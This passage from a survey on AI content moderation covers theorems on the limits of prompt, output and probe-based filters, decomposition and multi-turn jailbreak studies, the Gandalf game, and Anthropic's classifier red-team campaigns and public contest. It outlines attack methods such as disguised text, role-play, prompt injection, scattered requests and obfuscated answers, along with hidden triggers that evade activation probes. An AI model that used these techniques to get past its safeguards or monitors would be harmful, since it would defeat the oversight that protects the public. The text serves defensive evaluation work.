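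The other large qualification is the phrase "there exists a language model". The model in the proof checks each prompt for a concealed instruction and follows it, and Ball and colleagues admit that this behaviour may be contrived. They reply that flaws that once looked artificial have led to real attacks, as in 2016, when a thief took more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting what had seemed a theoretical edge case. They also argue that an outside body that can't inspect a model needs a filter that works for every model, so a single counterexample is enough. This is a good argument against a regulator relying on a universal filter, but a weaker one against a company that needs a filter only for a model it trained itself.

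A small experiment suggests that ordinary models share some of the weakness. Ball and colleagues rewrote 1,097 known jailbreak prompts so that they took some work to read. The share that got past an older version of Llama Guard rose from 34% to as much as 88%, and the share that got past Google's ShieldGemma rose from 79% to 92%. Both filters are small models from 2024 that missed many of the prompts even before the rewriting, so the figures are weak evidence about the best current filters. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than either the experiment or the proof supports. The theorem shows that a much weaker prompt filter cannot protect some models, but it does not establish whether the models people use are among them.

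The usual defence also includes an output filter. If the model answers a concealed request in plain language, this filter can read the answer without decoding the request. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem for output filters, in a stranger setting. For every model, there is another model of similar speed and a measure of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful outputs from harmless ones, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. But computing the measure of harm may take far longer than either the model or the filter has, as with a business plan whose damage appears only once somebody carries it out. They acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognize. A chemist can recognize instructions for a nerve agent on reading them, so the theorem is a poor guide to the content that companies most want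 to block, unless the model hides the instructions in a form that the user has time to decode and the filter doesn't.

The 2025 version also proves limits on stronger filters, which can have any amount of computing power short of what would break encryption. These results apply only if the model cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key. They would matter if somebody had sabotaged the model during development, but an ordinary user attacking an honest developer's model has no such help. Another theorem extends the limits to some filters that rewrite a suspicious prompt instead of blocking it.

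### Stronger filters, and filters that look inside

The obvious reply is to make the filter as strong as the model, but Ball and colleagues object that such a filter would cost about as much to run as the model, and that somebody would have to make sure it was safe. If the filter was safe, they ask, why not use it in place of the model? They put this question to Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who have proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals of its own and could act as a guardrail for systems that do pursue goals. Bengio's group accepts that the guardrail would have to be as intelligent as the system it oversees.

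A company might want both. It might trust a system to make judgments without wanting it to carry out tasks, and it might be willing to pay double to check the small share of requests that could lead to mass casualties. But those requests are hard to identify. Developers now use a two-stage arrangement, in which a first check that uses little compute selects which requests go to a second check that uses more. If the first check can't distinguish a concealed request from an innocent one, it won't send the concealed request on. The developer could get around this by running the first check on the answer as well, or by running the second check on a random sample of traffic. Even then, a filter as strong as the model may share many of its blind spots.

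Another response is to give the filter access to the model's internal state. The theorems of Ball and colleagues concern filters without that access. A classifier that reads the model's activations can use very little compute and still fall outside the theorems, since once the model has worked out a concealed request, the result may be visible in its activations and the filter doesn't have to repeat the work.

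Reading a model's internals does not guarantee detection, however. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) shows that, if one-way functions exist, a model can have a hidden set of triggers that no efficient probe of its activations can predict on new inputs. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. This is another existence proof, and the triggers follow a cryptographic rule that the proof builds in deliberately. Ordinary training has no evident reason to produce such a rule, so the result is a greater concern for a developer who suspects sabotage than for one who is trying to stop jailbreaks.

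### Rare behaviour and long prompts

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) studied the main model's own safety training. They proved that, under certain assumptions, if training makes a behaviour rare but not impossible, a long enough prompt can always bring it out.

They describe the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

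P₋ is an ill-behaved source, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved source before the user has typed anything. Safety training makes α very small. A prompt then shifts the weights, much as evidence shifts the odds on a bet. If each sentence of the prompt fits the ill-behaved source better by an average factor of e^β, then n sentences multiply the odds of bad behaviour by roughly e^(βn). This grows exponentially, so it eventually overcomes any α above zero. The theorem gives a length that is enough:

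n = (1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Here ε is the largest allowed gap between the model's average behaviour and that of the ill-behaved source. For Meta's Llama models and traits such as agreeableness, Wolf and colleagues estimated that log(1/α) was between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With ε at 0.01, the formula gives a length of about one to seven sentences. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer would add less than one and a half sentences.

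Safety training may even make a model easier to prompt into bad behaviour. In one comparison, β was about five times larger in a model with safety training than in one without it. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that the training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so easier to single out with a prompt.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions that the two sources differ clearly and that the ill-behaved one stays ill-behaved whatever the prompt. Nobody can extract such sources from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a separately trained, badly behaved model as a stand-in. They tested attitudes and opinions, and a model can express disagreeable ones without special knowledge. Working instructions for a weapon require expertise, and a prompt can change what a model will write but can't supply expertise the model lacks.

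Wolf and colleagues mention limiting prompt length as a possible guardrail, since a better-trained model takes a longer prompt to corrupt. But a limit of a few sentences would make the model useless for most work, and Vassilev notes that current models accept enough text to fill a library shelf. Other measures lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. Fixed instructions from the developer increase the required length in proportion to their own, and the model's refusals during a conversation also increase it. Generating n answers and keeping the best-behaved one increases it only by an amount proportional to log n. The theorem doesn't cover a filter outside the model, which might well detect a prompt full of ill-behaved text.

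In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) tried to close that gap by combining this argument with the one about weak filters. When they gave several filters more computing power, the rate of harmful outputs fell but levelled off above zero, which they take as a sign of a "harm floor". But they scored harm by looking for keywords, which can count a harmless warning as harmful, so the scoring may account for part of the floor.

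### Harmful wholes from harmless parts

A filter can judge every answer correctly and still fail if a user combines permitted answers into something the company would have blocked. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. In their extreme case, a filter allows the model only two different answers. Each answer can carry one bit of information, and a user can assemble any text from enough bits. If the model is capable and prompts face few restrictions, checking answers one at a time therefore cannot guarantee that nothing harmful gets out.

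In practice the user has to know how the parts fit together. For example, every dangerous text is made of letters, but knowing the alphabet doesn't help someone who doesn't know what to write. Glukhov and colleagues say that the real risk must be judged case by case.

A later paper, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), measures how much an attacker learns from a whole set of answers. Take a question with one correct and dangerous answer. If the attacker's confidence in that answer is p₀ before talking to the model and p afterwards, then

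leakage = p × log(p / p₀)

A rise in the attacker's confidence from 10% to 90% gives a leakage of about 2.0. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold but gives only about 0.02, because the attacker still has little idea which answer is right. A developer can use a measure like this to cap the expected leakage over a limited number of questions, for instance by withholding answers at random, and more often when they could reveal more. This guarantee can hold even when the attacker splits a harmful question into harmless-looking parts. Glukhov and colleagues also prove that it makes the model less useful to honest users, who need many of the same facts.

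A cap of this type has to apply to everything one person learns, but the company may not know which requests come from the same person. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show why this is hard to solve in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. Three accounts might each ask one permissible question. The account holders could be strangers, or one person could control all three accounts and combine the answers. The company's records are identical in both cases, so no rule based on those records can tell them apart, however capable the AI that applies it.

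The company may still be able to defend itself if the attacker gets only one attempt. If honest users who ask such questions return under accounts the company recognizes and attackers use new ones, a new account is a useful warning sign. If honest users also use new accounts, the company can stop more attacks only by blocking more honest requests. But Sun and colleagues prove that, for any small, fixed share of honest requests the company is willing to block, the attacker's chance of success approaches 100% as the number of retries grows.

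Sun and colleagues also tested ten defences on 91 harmful tasks, selected because they split into permissible parts, and on 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts. No defence stopped the attacks while blocking at most 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt. Because of how the tasks were selected, this figure doesn't show how many harmful projects could be split in this way.

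This weakens the case for relying on account bans, but only where new accounts are easy to open and hard to link to each other. If each account requires a checked identity or a substantial payment, retries become more difficult and can be traced. Sun and colleagues also suggest controlling how users run or apply the answers, which gives the company evidence it could not get from the requests alone.

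## Laboratory tests of moderation against fixed and adaptive attackers

Researchers use laboratory tests, in which they control both the attack and the defence, to measure how often real filters fail against the attacks people use, which cannot be derived from a theorem. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of forbidden requests, that get the attacker a forbidden answer. Some find that filters catch nearly every known jailbreak, while others break almost every defence they try. Much of this disagreement comes from whether the tests use a fixed set of attacks or let the attacker study the defence and adapt.

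### Known jailbreaks against a filtered model

Many jailbreak studies attack a model that has no moderation model around it. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin et al., 2026) tested established jailbreaks on models with filters on both the prompt and the answer. Nearly every technique was detected by at least one filter. Xin and colleagues concluded that earlier studies had probably overstated how often jailbreaks work in practice, because those studies counted a success as soon as the unmoderated model answered.

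A jailbreak can succeed much less often against a moderated system than against the bare model. Suppose a jailbreak gets a forbidden answer from the bare model 80% of the time. If the prompt filter stops 70% of those attempts and the answer filter stops half of the rest, the attacker sees a forbidden answer 12% of the time (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5).

But detection by "at least one" filter is a generous standard. A company that runs one or two filters misses what only the others would have caught, and a company that runs them all also gets all their false positives. If five filters each wrongly flag 1% of harmless prompts, with no overlap, together they block 5%. Xin and colleagues found that the filters still needed a better balance between catching harmful text and letting harmless text through.

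A more serious limitation is that the inventors of these jailbreaks designed them to defeat a model's safety training, not a filter. The study is therefore a good guide to how a filter handles old jailbreaks copied from a forum, but a poor guide to how it handles a skilled attacker who tries something else after being blocked.

### Attackers who learn from refusals

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much an attacker gains by trying again. They wrote 21 scenarios in which a language model does a routine task while an attacker controls part of the text it reads. In one, the model decides which papers a conference should accept, and the attacker writes the rebuttal for a paper that scored too low. A program then checks whether the attacker got the forbidden result.

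Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender across 945 contests. Each contest lasted up to 15 rounds. After a failed round, the attacker read the defender's reply and wrote a new attack, while the defender had no memory of earlier rounds. The table gives the share of contests that the attacker won within a given number of rounds.

| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending | All contests |
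|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

If the test had ended after one round, two of the three models would have had perfect scores. The rates were still rising at round 15, so the last row does not show their maximum. The rates also depend on how successes are counted. In the ICML conference abstract, Jain and colleagues gave the 15-round range as 8.3% to 19.0%. In the later version, a broader check that counted forbidden text anywhere in a reply, even inside a refusal, raised the total from 108 successes to 152.

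The attackers needed both more tries and the chance to learn from the replies. Jain and colleagues compared two groups of attackers on three scenarios, with 15 tries for both groups. Those that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while those that started afresh each time won none.

Memory also helped the defender. When the defending model could see the earlier rounds, the attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31%. It was 15% when the attacker's instructions also took that memory into account. These results support giving a judge access to the account's history.

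Most of these scenarios involve prompt injection, and the defending models had no separate moderation model. The results are still relevant to moderation because a classifier that judges each exchange on its own, like a defender without memory, lets the attacker keep revising until something passes. A classifier that returns only a standard refusal might reveal less than a defender that replies at length, but the attacker still learns which attempts it blocked.

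To see how a fixed test would have compared, Jain and colleagues replayed the attacks from 62 successful contests word for word. These attacks worked in 67% of trials against the model they originally beat, but in only 12% against the other two. Attacks collected against one system can therefore make a different system look much safer than it is.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found a similar gap when it tested AI agents for hijacking, a form of prompt injection in which planted text makes an agent carry out an attacker's task. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed attacks for that model, and the best succeeded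 81% of the time on tasks they had not used to develop it.

Longer conversations do not always favour the attacker. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* describes tests by the technology company Cisco in which the success rates of single-message and longer attacks differed by at least 15 percentage points for more than half of the models. But all three of Amazon's Nova models resisted the longer attacks better than the single messages. Only about 8% of the longer attacks succeeded against one of them, the lowest rate in the group.

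*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adapted its attacks to 12 published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. For most of the 12, the designers had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

### How to test a defence

The gap between near zero and more than 90% suggests that a good score on a fixed test should be a minimum requirement. A defence that fails against old jailbreaks is weak, but passing shows only that those jailbreaks do not work. Developers can still use fixed tests to check that an update has not made old jailbreaks work again, and the tests are cheap enough to repeat on every new version.

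Testing a defence against new attacks requires someone to design them, preferably someone who wants the defence to fail. The designers of a defence have little incentive to keep looking for weaknesses after their first few attempts fail. Different attackers also find different weaknesses. In the tests by Jain and colleagues, the three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one did alone, although together they also had three times as many contests.

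A single average can hide the weaknesses that matter most. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had overall success rates that were not statistically distinguishable. But in a larger set of contests on selected scenarios, Opus revealed a previous user's password in 30 of 60, compared with 6 of 60 for GPT-5.4 and 3 of 60 for Gemini. Gemini accepted forged reviewer scores in 26 of 60 contests, while Opus never did. Tasks also differ in how much damage they do, which is why CAISI recommends reporting results task by task. An average counts a hijacked agent that sends a harmless email the same as one that runs a malicious program.

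Testers also need to attack again after a patch. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defender's instructions telling it to distrust later additions that contradict the original material. Across six scenarios, the attacker's success rate fell from 41% to 26%. The paragraph stopped every attack in two scenarios that relied on false claims of authority, but in the password scenario the attacker won 18 of 45 contests both before and after the change. Testing the patch only on false claims of authority would have missed this remaining weakness.

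An adaptive test can also be unfair to the defender, who usually has to keep the same defence while the attacker revises the attack. In a live service, the developer can revise the defence too. An adaptive test shows whether a capable attacker can beat the current version, but it would take several rounds, with patches between them, to learn whether attacks become harder to find. Nasr and colleagues include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which can make such patches. Breaking one defence also doesn't show how much protection it would add as one of several layers.

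### Security and usefulness

A success rate means little without some measure of how much the defence disrupts ordinary users. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) includes this disruption in its threat model, a description of who attacks a system and what they can do. In this model, a developer chooses a defence, and an attacker sends a series of prompts, using each reply to improve the next one. Ordinary users also send prompts, some of which the defence blocks by mistake.

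They measure security by the attacker failure rate, the share of attackers who never succeed in a whole session, however many prompts they send. They measure usefulness by the session completion rate, the share of ordinary sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. The developer's aim is to maximize a weighted average of the two:

value = (1 − λ) × attacker failure rate + λ × session completion rate

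Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses the weight the developer gives to ordinary users. Suppose a mild defence stops 90% of attackers and leaves 95% of ordinary sessions undisturbed, while a strict one stops 98% of attackers and leaves 80% undisturbed. With λ at 0.5, the mild defence scores higher, by 0.925 to 0.89. With λ at 0.1, the strict one scores higher, by 0.962 to 0.905. Two researchers with the same data can therefore recommend different defences if they choose λ for different uses, such as a shopping chatbot or a model that could help someone make nerve agents.

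The attacks came from Gandalf, an online game run by the security company Lakera, in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a password. More than a million people have played it since May 2023. In October and November 2024, Lakera ran a version that randomly assigned each player to one of three OpenAI models and one of three applications: a general chatbot, a text summarizer or a chatbot restricted to one topic. Lakera collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players.

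Players had to beat a series of defences, including a word filter, a long set of instructions to keep the password secret, and a separate AI judge that read the prompt and the reply together. The final level combined all three. Everyone who reached it had already beaten each of the three separately, but only 2.9% beat the combination in the general chatbot, 6.3% in the summarizer and 6.4% in the restricted chatbot.

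That is good evidence for using several layers. Pfister and colleagues also resubmitted the last prompt from each session to each of the three defences, and all three blocked only 14.5% of these prompts. The judge was another copy of the chatbot's model, as in Armstrong and Gorman's proposal, yet it and the other defences evidently caught different attacks. However, the figure exaggerates the difference, because many of these prompts had already beaten at least one defence.

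The success rates at the final level were also low partly because some players gave up. A session ended when a player either found the password or stopped playing, so a player who got bored counted as a failed attacker. Someone with more to gain than the next level of a game might have kept going.

Pfister and colleagues tested defences on two sets of harmless prompts, 1,000 everyday ones and 60 they had written to look suspicious. For most defences, the two sets gave very different completion rates, so how useful a defence appeared depended heavily on the choice of prompts. They also found that strong secrecy instructions shortened the chatbot's answers to harmless questions and changed their content, even when it didn't refuse. Counting blocked prompts misses this effect. A separate moderation model avoids it because it leaves the answers it allows unchanged.

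A competition run by Jain and colleagues suggests that a model can be made more secure without becoming much less useful. Teams wrote software to protect the same small open model, gpt-oss-20b, against attackers who had up to ten rounds. The organizers' basic defence lost 29.6% of its contests, while one team's defence lost only 8.5%. In earlier tests, that team's defence gave helpful answers to 97.8% of harmless requests at the first attempt, compared with 97.1% for the basic defence. Across the teams, security and usefulness were almost unrelated. But the harmless requests came from separate practice scenarios, an AI judge marked the answers, and the teams may have changed their software between the two tests. A harder set of harmless requests might also have shown that the more secure defences were less useful.

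### What retries achieve

An attacker who learns nothing from failure still gains from trying again. If each of N independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. When p is 1 in 1,000, that chance passes 50% at the 693rd attempt and reaches 63% after 1,000.

Rate limits slow this down. At ten attempts a day, 1,000 attempts take 100 days, and the chance of success on any one day is about 1%. The overall chance of success is the same if nothing else changes, but the developer has more than three months to notice the attempts or fix the weakness.

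Bans reduce the number of attempts. The attacker's chance of success falls to 4.9% if the developer closes the account after 50 tries, and to 0.3% if it closes the account after three. To get back to 63%, the attacker would need 20 accounts that last 50 tries each, or 334 that last three.

Bans work best against attackers whose failed attempts are detected before they succeed. Pfister and colleagues examined the attacks that had got past all three of their defences. Ending each session after the combined defence had flagged three prompts would have stopped 75% of these attacks, because the players' earlier attempts would already have been flagged three times. But the players did not face this rule when they wrote their prompts. If they had known about it, they might have taken more care or practised elsewhere first.

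Strict bans also affect harmless users. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless prompts, a person who sends 1,000 of them has about an 88% chance of getting three or more flags. A permanent ban after the third flag would therefore remove most heavy users. To avoid this, the developer would have to count only recent flags or have a person review the account before closing it.

The 63% figure also assumes the model is equally likely to answer every forbidden request. Suppose instead that out of 100 requests, the model answers one on a tenth of attempts and never answers the other 99. The average success rate is still one in 1,000, but after 1,000 tries on each request the attacker has answers to only 1% of them. In CAISI's tests, 25 tries raised the average success rate on five hijacking tasks from 57% to 80%. If every task had a 57% chance of success on each try, each would almost certainly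 have succeeded within 25 tries, so some tasks must have been much harder than others.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for such differences by assuming that the chance of success varies from request to request according to a standard statistical curve, the beta distribution. For large numbers of tries, this gives

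share of requests answered after N tries ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)

C and α are constants estimated from a smaller test. When α is lower, more requests have almost no chance of success, and the overall success rate rises more slowly with retries. For example, if α is 0.4 and an attacker has gotten answers to 40% of the requests after 100 tries each, the formula predicts 76% after 1,000. Using 100 tries per request, the method predicted the results of 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

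Feng and colleagues also found that the attack that works best on the first try may not work best over many tries. Against the model GPT-4.1-mini, one attack started behind another but had overtaken it by the 15th try. A developer who ranked the two by first-try success would have misjudged which was the greater threat over repeated tries. The formula treats attempts as independent, so it leaves out anything an attacker learns from earlier ones.

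### Advantages that outsiders lack

Laboratory attackers often know things that an outsider would have to discover. Gandalf's players saw a hint about the defence at each level. The attacking models in *Adaptive Adversaries* received feedback from the scoring program as well as the defender's replies. When developers publish a defence, a researcher can read how it works and test thousands of prompts on a private copy without the developers seeing any of them. Anthropic and OpenAI keep many details of their classifiers private, so an outsider has to learn about them by sending prompts to the live service, where the developer can record each one.

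Researchers can also make many queries. The 945 contests run by Jain and colleagues involved about 26,000 calls to language models, roughly half of them to the defenders, and no one closed the attackers' accounts or slowed them down. A live service might well ban an attacker for the same traffic. An outsider could avoid this by practising on a different model, but only 12% of attacks worked when replayed on other models, which suggests that most would not carry over unchanged.

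But some laboratory attackers are weaker than real ones. Jain and colleagues note that their attacking models sometimes refuse to write an attack, and that human red-teamers can pursue strategies these models have learned to avoid. Fifteen rounds is also far fewer than a person could try in weeks of work on one target, so a low success rate in such a test does not guarantee safety.

A player who extracts a password from Gandalf can also tell that they have succeeded, because the game checks the password, but someone who extracts a recipe for a toxin still has to work out whether it is correct.

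## Red-team campaigns and a public contest against Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are the best-documented AI moderation system in commercial use. The company has published how it built two generations of them, how outsiders attacked each one and what it changed afterwards. Unlike real attackers, these outsiders could find out whether a jailbreak had produced anything detailed enough to count as a success, because a language model graded each answer they extracted by comparing it with one from a model that had no safeguards.

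### From written rules to training examples

The first generation of classifiers dates from early 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how it starts from a constitution that lists what to block and what to allow. The version for chemical weapons blocks help with acquiring, producing and dispersing restricted chemicals. It allows medicines, cleaning products and school chemistry. It also allows some plainly harmful topics, such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons.

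To turn these rules into training examples, the researchers use a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic has trained to assist with anything. The model writes questions on each listed topic, along with harmful and harmless answers. A second model removes any refusals. The researchers then create more examples by translating the remaining ones, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They add harmless text from contractors and train the classifiers on the full set. When a new danger appears, they can add a line to the constitution and run the process again, without collecting examples by hand.

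Adding examples generated from the list of permitted topics improved robustness by more than 40%. The researchers fix in advance how many harmless requests a classifier may block. If a classifier confuses ordinary chemistry with weapons chemistry, they can stay within that limit only by setting it so leniently that it misses real attacks.

The best classifiers came from models that had no chat training. Sharma and colleagues suspect that a model trained as an assistant has learned a broader notion of harm, which conflicts with the classifier's narrower rule. Such a model may, for example, treat all talk of explosives as dangerous. Alloula and colleagues later found similar interference in judges that received new rules in a prompt.

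### Stopping an answer partway

The first generation used separate classifiers for prompts and answers. Anthropic trained the input classifier on harmful requests and on attempts to set up a code between the user and the model, since a coded answer might get past the output classifier.

A chatbot displays its answer as it writes, so a check at the end would come too late. After every token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier therefore estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

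Each training example has a single label, y, which is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The training process compares the classifier's estimate at every position with that label and tries to minimize

loss = λ × L(text) + Σ L(y, p(y = 1 | first t tokens))

The sum runs over every position t in the answer and penalizes estimates that are far from the label. L(text) is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly, and λ sets its weight. This term keeps the classifier from drifting too far from the language model it started as. Training first uses the estimate at each position separately, then gradually shifts to the highest estimate so far, because in real use one high score ends the answer and later low scores can't restart it.

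An answer could still reveal harmful information before the output classifier stops it. To test this, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. They cut each answer blocked by the output classifier at the point where it would have stopped, and used a language model to check whether the text before the cut was already harmful. The model classified 117 of these partial answers as harmful, about 1.2% of the 10,000 attempts.

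### Ten questions and a prototype that refused too much

Anthropic first tested a prototype in which classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded the same model. It invited 405 people through HackerOne to attack the system, and 183 took an active part over two months. They received ten forbidden questions and a description of the system's design. A single jailbreak that worked on all ten could earn up to $15,000. An answer counted if its score against a list of expected technical details was at least half that of a typical answer from the helpful-only model.

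None of the 113 reports that participants submitted succeeded on all ten questions. Nine met the half-detail standard on at least seven questions, but the best report succeeded on only five when Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives. The researchers estimated the total effort from usage logs and participants' reported hours. The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so the "3,000 hours" in the paper's summary is just below that interval.

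The prototype that showed this robustness also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, which is too much for any company to use it in a real product. A filter that strict will stop many attacks just because it blocks such a large share of all requests.

The grading was also easier to defeat than the classifiers. Many of the highest-scoring participants reworded a question until it was vague and harmless, then scored points because the general laboratory advice they received shared terms with the list of expected details. Others got very long answers, which contained more of those terms because of their length. When the researchers read such answers, they judged them much less useful to a weapon-maker than the scores implied. But participants who could earn money by beating the grader had less reason to look for a better way past the classifiers.

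One reported jailbreak seemed to work on all ten questions. The output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful text, but a bug in the surrounding software had let through up to 128 more tokens. An attacker on a live service could have exploited the same bug.

The campaign also left a large collection of prompts that people had written to attack this system, most of which had failed. Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of them against different combinations of safeguards. Safety training alone made little difference, since about 16% of the prompts got a harmful answer from the helpful-only model and about 14% got one from the safety-trained version. Adding the input classifier reduced the figure to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

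How much partial answers help an attacker depends on the project. Sharma and colleagues considered one with many steps, all of which must succeed. They assumed that a novice completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. They generously based the attacker on their most successful participant, with full detail on 60% of steps and half detail on the rest. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Over ten steps, the chance of finishing falls from about 60% without safeguards to about 7% with them. The percentages are guesses, and a real novice who failed at a step could ask again. Still, the calculation shows why a jailbreak that works on every question worries Anthropic far more than one that works on half of them.

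### A version that could be deployed

For the revised version, the researchers built both classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, lengthened the list of permitted topics and generated more training examples. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the blog post that accompanied the paper, they then tried 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks about chemical weapons. These succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers in place, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* reported an 81.6% reduction, which is the difference in percentage points.

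The 86% is also not a typical success rate for jailbreaks, because the researchers tested only prompts that had drawn a harmful answer from the helpful-only model. Some of these prompts used disguises absent from the classifiers' training data, which makes the classifiers' result more impressive. But nobody revised an attack after it failed, and Nasr and colleagues beat most of the 12 defences they tested by revising failed attacks.

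In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase. They increased the computation needed by 23.7%. The burden on chemists was much heavier, with the classifiers blocking 26% of the harmless chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, compared with 1.5% in an easier set. Larger classifiers generally blocked fewer such questions at the same level of robustness, so the smaller ones' limited knowledge of chemistry seems to have been part of the problem. Anthropic has since manually vetted some users and allowed them to work without these classifiers.

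At this stage, people had spent thousands of hours attacking a system that was too strict for commercial use. The system that might be released had been tested only against synthetic attacks.

### Eight levels in seven days

Anthropic opened a public contest on 3 February 2025. Anyone could attack a copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers for chemical weapons content. The contest had eight levels, each with one forbidden question. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

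By 10 February, 339 participants had exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the system, over roughly 3,700 hours. For five days nobody passed all eight levels, and then four participants did. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. It called another participant's jailbreak borderline because they had to supply parts of the answer to the last question and adapt the method for some others. The remaining two winners used several different jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

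The most successful methods included disguised text, role-play and prompt injection, all of which were already familiar. None required access to the model's internals or much computing power.

The contest had technical faults too. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reported an interface bug that let some players advance without jailbreaking the model. The automated grader, a Claude model, refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and about 10% on the fourth question, apparently because they looked harmful. Anthropic found that fixing these refusals would have changed the outcome of only 0.26% of submissions, and it regraded the two players who had stopped just short of the last level.

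The contest showed that a universal jailbreak existed for this version and that a few hundred people could find it within a week. It is less clear how hard this would have been on a live service, where Anthropic could have patched weaknesses as they appeared. Players had the advantage of instant feedback from the grader and classifiers that stayed unchanged all week, but they had to stop on 10 February, and a real attacker would not have.

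### What the first design missed

Later that spring, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced rewards of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of updated classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In May the participants moved on to Claude Opus 4.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, count a jailbreak as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Attackers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries against separate input and output classifiers, the design that had survived the first campaign. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and the attackers who found those four reported spending an average of 27 hours on each.

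The successful attacks exposed two kinds of weakness. Reconstruction attacks scatter pieces of a harmful request through a longer, harmless text, and the main model puts them back together. Output obfuscation attacks have the model disguise its answer.

These disguises also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer multiple-choice GPQA questions in the format that two such attacks impose. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other, while guessing would score about 25%. An attacker might therefore get past the classifier but receive a wrong recipe. However, the gap between the two attacks' scores suggests that some disguises weaken the model much less than others, and an attacker can keep looking for one that weakens it less.

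### A classifier that reads both sides

The first fix replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It reads the prompt before the model starts to answer, then rereads the growing answer in small batches, along with the prompt. This helps it detect disguised answers, as well as scattered requests once the model has started to reassemble them.

This took no special training, because the existing input classifier worked well on whole exchanges. But using it to read answers as well increased computation by half, because it was larger than the small model that had served as the output classifier.

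Attackers found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries to the new system, a little under half the earlier rate. At the earlier rate they would have found about four, so the apparent improvement is a difference of only two vulnerabilities. One of the two vulnerabilities they found worked on all eight questions, and its finder reported spending 100 hours on it.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

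The second repair, meant to save money, was a two-stage check. Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the main one. The smaller classifier blocks nothing itself, so it can raise many false alarms without annoying anyone. They set its threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests, and it passed about 10% of traffic to the main classifier.

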